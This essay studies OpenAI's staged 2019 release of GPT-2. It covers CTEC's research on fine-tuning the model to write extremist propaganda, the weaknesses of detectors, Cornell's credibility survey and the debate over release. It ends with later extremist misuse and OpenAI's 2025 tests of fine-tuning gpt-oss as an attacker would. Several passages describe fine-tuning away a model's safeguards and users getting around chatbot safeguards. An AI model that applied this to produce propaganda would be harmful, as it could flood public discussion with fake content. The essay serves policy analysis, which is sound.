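Research on false positives is just as important to CTEC's argument, and it confirms that a rate measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that one widely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. Other detectors, with thresholds set on human Kazakh text, had false-positive rates of only 0.6% to 1.4% but missed much of the machine text. Those rates are about as low as CTEC could have hoped for from Grover, but they would still produce 6 to 14 false flags per 1,000 human posts. *Same Origin,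 Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, found that calibration depends sharply on genre and concluded that a "machine" verdict cannot justify an accusation. Anyone using CTEC's method would first have to test the detector on genuine posts from the same movement, in the same language and on the same platform.

CTEC's preference for judging networks over single posts has held up better than its choice of numbers. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) likewise recommends using several writing samples to decide whether an account or other source is authentic. Dawkins and colleagues advise combining text with other evidence, such as how often an account posts and whether groups of accounts act together.

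Machine-written text is now weaker grounds for suspicion, though, because ordinary people use language models too. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) looked for machine-written text on Reddit, counting only longer texts that its detector flagged with very high confidence. The share of flagged comments peaked in 2023 at 1.3% in the politics forum and 6.3% in a forum where people ask scientists questions. Both forums would have come under suspicion under CTEC's rule of one or two percent.

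## How the findings entered OpenAI's report and release decision

When OpenAI released the 774M version of GPT-2 in August 2019, it promised that its partners' research would "factor into" its decision about the 1.5B version. By the time it released that version in November, its publications had featured CTEC's study prominently, but there is little sign that the study influenced the decision.

### How the wording changed

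In the August version of its report, OpenAI listed CTEC as a partner and thanked Blazakis and Newhouse for their feedback, but included no CTEC authors. In the November version, Solaiman and colleagues listed all three CTEC researchers as authors, summarised their study in the section on misuse and reprinted it as Appendix D. OpenAI also listed the study as the second of five findings in its release post.

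| Document | On misuse | On detection |
|---|---|---|
| CTEC's own report | Extremists "may be able to" build a propaganda generator; the fine-tuned models "appear adept" at consistent text | Fine-tuning greatly reduces Grover's accuracy, according to initial results from a small sample |
| Summary in the November report | CTEC's results suggest that the models keep to their ideology, as measured by proxies | The same result, described as initial work, without the small sample |
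| OpenAI's release post | Extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse" | Detectors can give experts "reasonable suspicion" that someone is using a model |

The summary is fair, and it mentions the reader survey that CTEC still planned to run. OpenAI's release post left out most of the caveats. CTEC had shown that researchers could make GPT-2 write in the style of four movements, and OpenAI presented this as a finding about what extremist groups can do. That inference is plausible because the method required few resources, but CTEC had left it to the survey to test whether the text would be of any use to a group.

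OpenAI changed the detection result more. It repeated the "reasonable suspicion" argument but omitted the condition that experts can trust the detector's "human" labels. It also applied the argument to machine-learning detectors in general, although CTEC had tested only Grover. OpenAI left out CTEC's more pessimistic conclusion that real-time detection was unrealistic, though the next finding in OpenAI's report warned that detection is difficult.

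CTEC's own publicity was no more careful than the one-paragraph summary of its findings. In its announcement of the paper, the Middlebury Institute predicted that extremists would probably make advanced language models one of their chief propaganda tools, but the study did not test this. Two weeks after the release, *Wired* published *To See the Future of Disinformation, You Build Robo-Trolls* (Simonite, 2019), which described Blazakis's "automated far-right propagandist" as one that "knows the hits".

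In August, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "minimal potential for misuse". In November, it narrowed this to "minimal evidence of planned misuse". OpenAI did not explain the change, but the earlier phrase would have been hard to defend in a report with CTEC's study attached.

### Cornell's survey

The finding that OpenAI explicitly tied to its release decision came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, whose study is Appendix E of the November report. They tested whether larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more credible news. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three model sizes, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody selected or edited the stories.

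For each model size, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a credibility index from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B. Each model has roughly twice as many parameters as the one before. The first doubling raised the average by 0.65 points and the second by 0.19. The second increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that these results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model".

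A non-significant difference among 200 readers per model doesn't show that the models are equally credible, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to make the difference significant. They also noticed that 38 readers gave the largest model a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774M model. This gap could easily be chance too, but the most credible stories matter most to a propagandist, who can throw away bad output and post the rest.

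In August, OpenAI had drawn the opposite lesson from an earlier Cornell experiment, saying that such results made it more cautious. In that experiment, for which a person picked some of the samples, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The earlier experiment tested whether synthetic news is convincing at all, while the later one tested whether a larger model is more convincing than the one already public.

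The second question is the right one for a decision about a single release. It works less well for a staged release, because every step can look small while the total grows. The largest jump Cornell measured was from 355M to 774M, and Kreps and McCain reported it in October, two months after OpenAI released the 774M model.

Credible text also isn't necessarily harmful. Kreps, McCain and OpenAI's Miles Brundage later studied whether GPT-2's news stories were persuasive as well as credible. They found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy, according to APSA's *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*.

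### The missing comparison

Cornell compared model sizes, but it used news stories and did not fine-tune the models. CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, but it did not report a comparison of sizes or say which size it used. So neither partner measured what the 1.5B model would add for an extremist who already had the 774M one. The comparison seems to have been possible, since OpenAI had announced in August that its partners would analyse both.

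Without a comparison to the smaller versions of GPT-2, CTEC's finding that the model can be fine-tuned for misuse could support either releasing or withholding the 1.5B version. The finding would have been a good reason to withhold it if no smaller version could write passable propaganda, but it would be just as true if they all could.

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to compare the "misusability" of two language models, especially when fine-tuning is involved. They suggested comparing the time and expertise needed to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality with and without a model's help. CTEC could have done this by fine-tuning each size of GPT-2 on the same corpus and counting how many usable posts a person could get from each in an hour.

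Even with that number, OpenAI would have needed something to compare it with. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan, but never published what sort of finding would do so. In its November report, it acknowledged that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult and called for "principled decision-making frameworks". It is therefore hard to say what CTEC finding would have stopped the release.

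### Which attackers OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's other main reason was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had been watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people there discussing how to misuse GPT-2, apparently because of the publicity in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. They showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found few explicit plans and no clear sign that they were sharing malicious code. By November it had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no progress towards doing it.

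This is decent evidence about amateurs who talk in public, but much weaker evidence about organised extremists. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse identified private message boards, Discord servers and invitation-only forums as the communities most likely to inspire violence in the near term, and OpenAI's monitoring of public forums would have missed these. OpenAI acknowledged that capable groups could be working out of sight. The 774M model had also been public for less than three months, which left little time for anyone to misuse it and be caught.

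Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with few skills or resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build something like a spambot. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

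The November report mentions CTEC's work under the top tier, as an example of how OpenAI was helping others defend against such groups. This placement is odd because CTEC had deliberately used a modest machine to imitate groups without a state sponsor, and a group that can fine-tune a model on a rented computer belongs in the middle tier.

The placement matters because OpenAI concluded that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. A state could train its own GPT-2, so a delay would hardly affect it, but a delay might have hindered the groups CTEC imitated. OpenAI also concluded that threats from the lower tiers were less immediate than it had thought. OpenAI never discussed this conclusion alongside CTEC's findings, but the two are compatible, because CTEC tested what such groups could do and OpenAI was watching for signs that they intended to do it.

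### The case for releasing the model

The strongest argument for release was that withholding the model no longer achieved much. In the week OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so it would need about 80 processors for a month, or roughly $50,000 of rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard thought that the most dangerous users, such as a foreign power trying to sway an election, could easily pay this, while people who might build defences often could not. He set out the case for release but said he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

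Others were more certain that access to the models helps defence. In an article reproduced in the Information Professionals Association's *How A.I. Could Be Weaponized to Spread Disinformation*, Yejin Choi, who worked on Grover, argued that developers must release such tools so that other researchers can learn to identify their output. Manohar Paluri of Facebook said, "If you have the generative model, you have the ability to fight it."

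A small extremist group of the kind CTEC studied probably doesn't have the $100,000 that Howard estimated for training a model, but it can afford to rent one machine overnight and fine-tune a model that somebody else has published. OpenAI's refusal to publish was therefore an obstacle for such a group until someone else published an equivalent. The Brown University students did roughly that in August, and OpenAI noted in November that other developers had since released larger models. By then the obstacle was mostly gone, which is a better reason for the release than the monitoring or Cornell's survey.

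At least one CTEC researcher did not want the study to block GPT-2's release. Commenting on the forum Hacker News in 2019 as newhaus1994, the researcher, evidently Newhouse, wrote that he and his team generally supported open-sourcing technology and hoped to help answer the question "it's already released, what are we going to do now?" He thought that concentrating the technology in a few hands would do damage over years, while automated propaganda would increase within months.

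### The case for holding it back longer

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended withholding the full model in The Gradient article *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He was worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. He noted that many fake public comments in the US dispute over net neutrality were recognizable because they followed almost the same template. Hiring people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied ones on any headline, and they wouldn't need to be especially coherent.

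This is close to CTEC's worry about flooded conversations, and it explains why GPT-2's trouble with long texts was only somewhat reassuring. Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to have the model under contract for specific research, much as OpenAI's partners did. But he expected a replica to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and he conceded that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. He argued for restraint largely because of the precedent it would set. He wanted researchers to practise it on a model with limited consequences, and lawmakers to have time to respond, before a more dangerous model arrived.

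### Was the danger overstated?

Howard reported that the initial reaction among language researchers was largely negative. They saw GPT-2 as a bigger version of an existing model and the secrecy as a way of getting attention. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, makes a similar charge about Anthropic, which several of GPT-2's developers went on to found. He regards the 2019 announcement as an early example of a pattern in which a developer declares a model dangerous and then releases it anyway. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also says the harms "never materialized", but suggests that this was partly because alternatives to GPT-2 were already available.

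OpenAI later agreed with part of this view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, it wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributed this to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden jump, under which weak systems were useful mainly for practice. The wording may once have been harsher, since TheZvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the same passage with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized".

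Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he wrote that none of the caution had been based on AGI arriving suddenly. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with the company's current practice of deploying models step by step and learning from each one. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act".

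The record from 2019 favours Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive. OpenAI's stated concerns were fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, none of which depends on a theory of AGI. "100% consistent" is slightly overstated, because OpenAI at first withheld the larger models and, as The Decoder points out, moved to a staged release only in May. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof applies directly to CTEC's study, which showed that misuse was possible but could not have shown that it was imminent.

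Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, took a middle position in a 2024 essay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. Training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch now costs about $20, according to Willison, so any protection secrecy gave in 2019 could not have lasted.

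### How extremists have used language models since

The better-known cases mostly involve ordinary AI products rather than models that extremists trained themselves. In 2024, supporters of the Islamic State circulated video bulletins with synthetic newsreaders. The same year Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched chatbots with written instructions to deny the Holocaust, a method closer to what CTEC did with GPT-3 than to fine-tuning. A serious misuse unrelated to propaganda emerged in 2025, when US authorities said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

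The most prominent case involving a fine-tuned model is still the 4chan bot that YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made as a stunt in 2022. There is no equally well-known real example of CTEC's scenario, in which an extremist group trains a model on its own writings and floods public conversations with the output. This is only limited evidence against the 2019 fears, because detectors miss most fine-tuned text and a competent campaign might pass for genuine supporters. Chatbots have also made fine-tuning less necessary, at least for users who can get around the provider's safeguards.

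### OpenAI's tests before its 2025 open-weight release

Fine-tuning is still the main concern for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can train the safeguards away. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, to test what an attacker could do, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they most feared serious harm. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from other developers.

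The fine-tuned gpt-oss model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, it did only slightly better than the open models attackers could already download. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss. In 2019, OpenAI had neither a published threshold nor a comparison of a fine-tuned model with what attackers already had.

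But the tests did not cover propaganda. That April, OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It planned to deal with them through its usage rules and by monitoring how people used its products. OpenAI can monitor a chatbot on its servers, but not a model that an extremist group has downloaded and fine-tuned on its own machine, which is the case CTEC studied.
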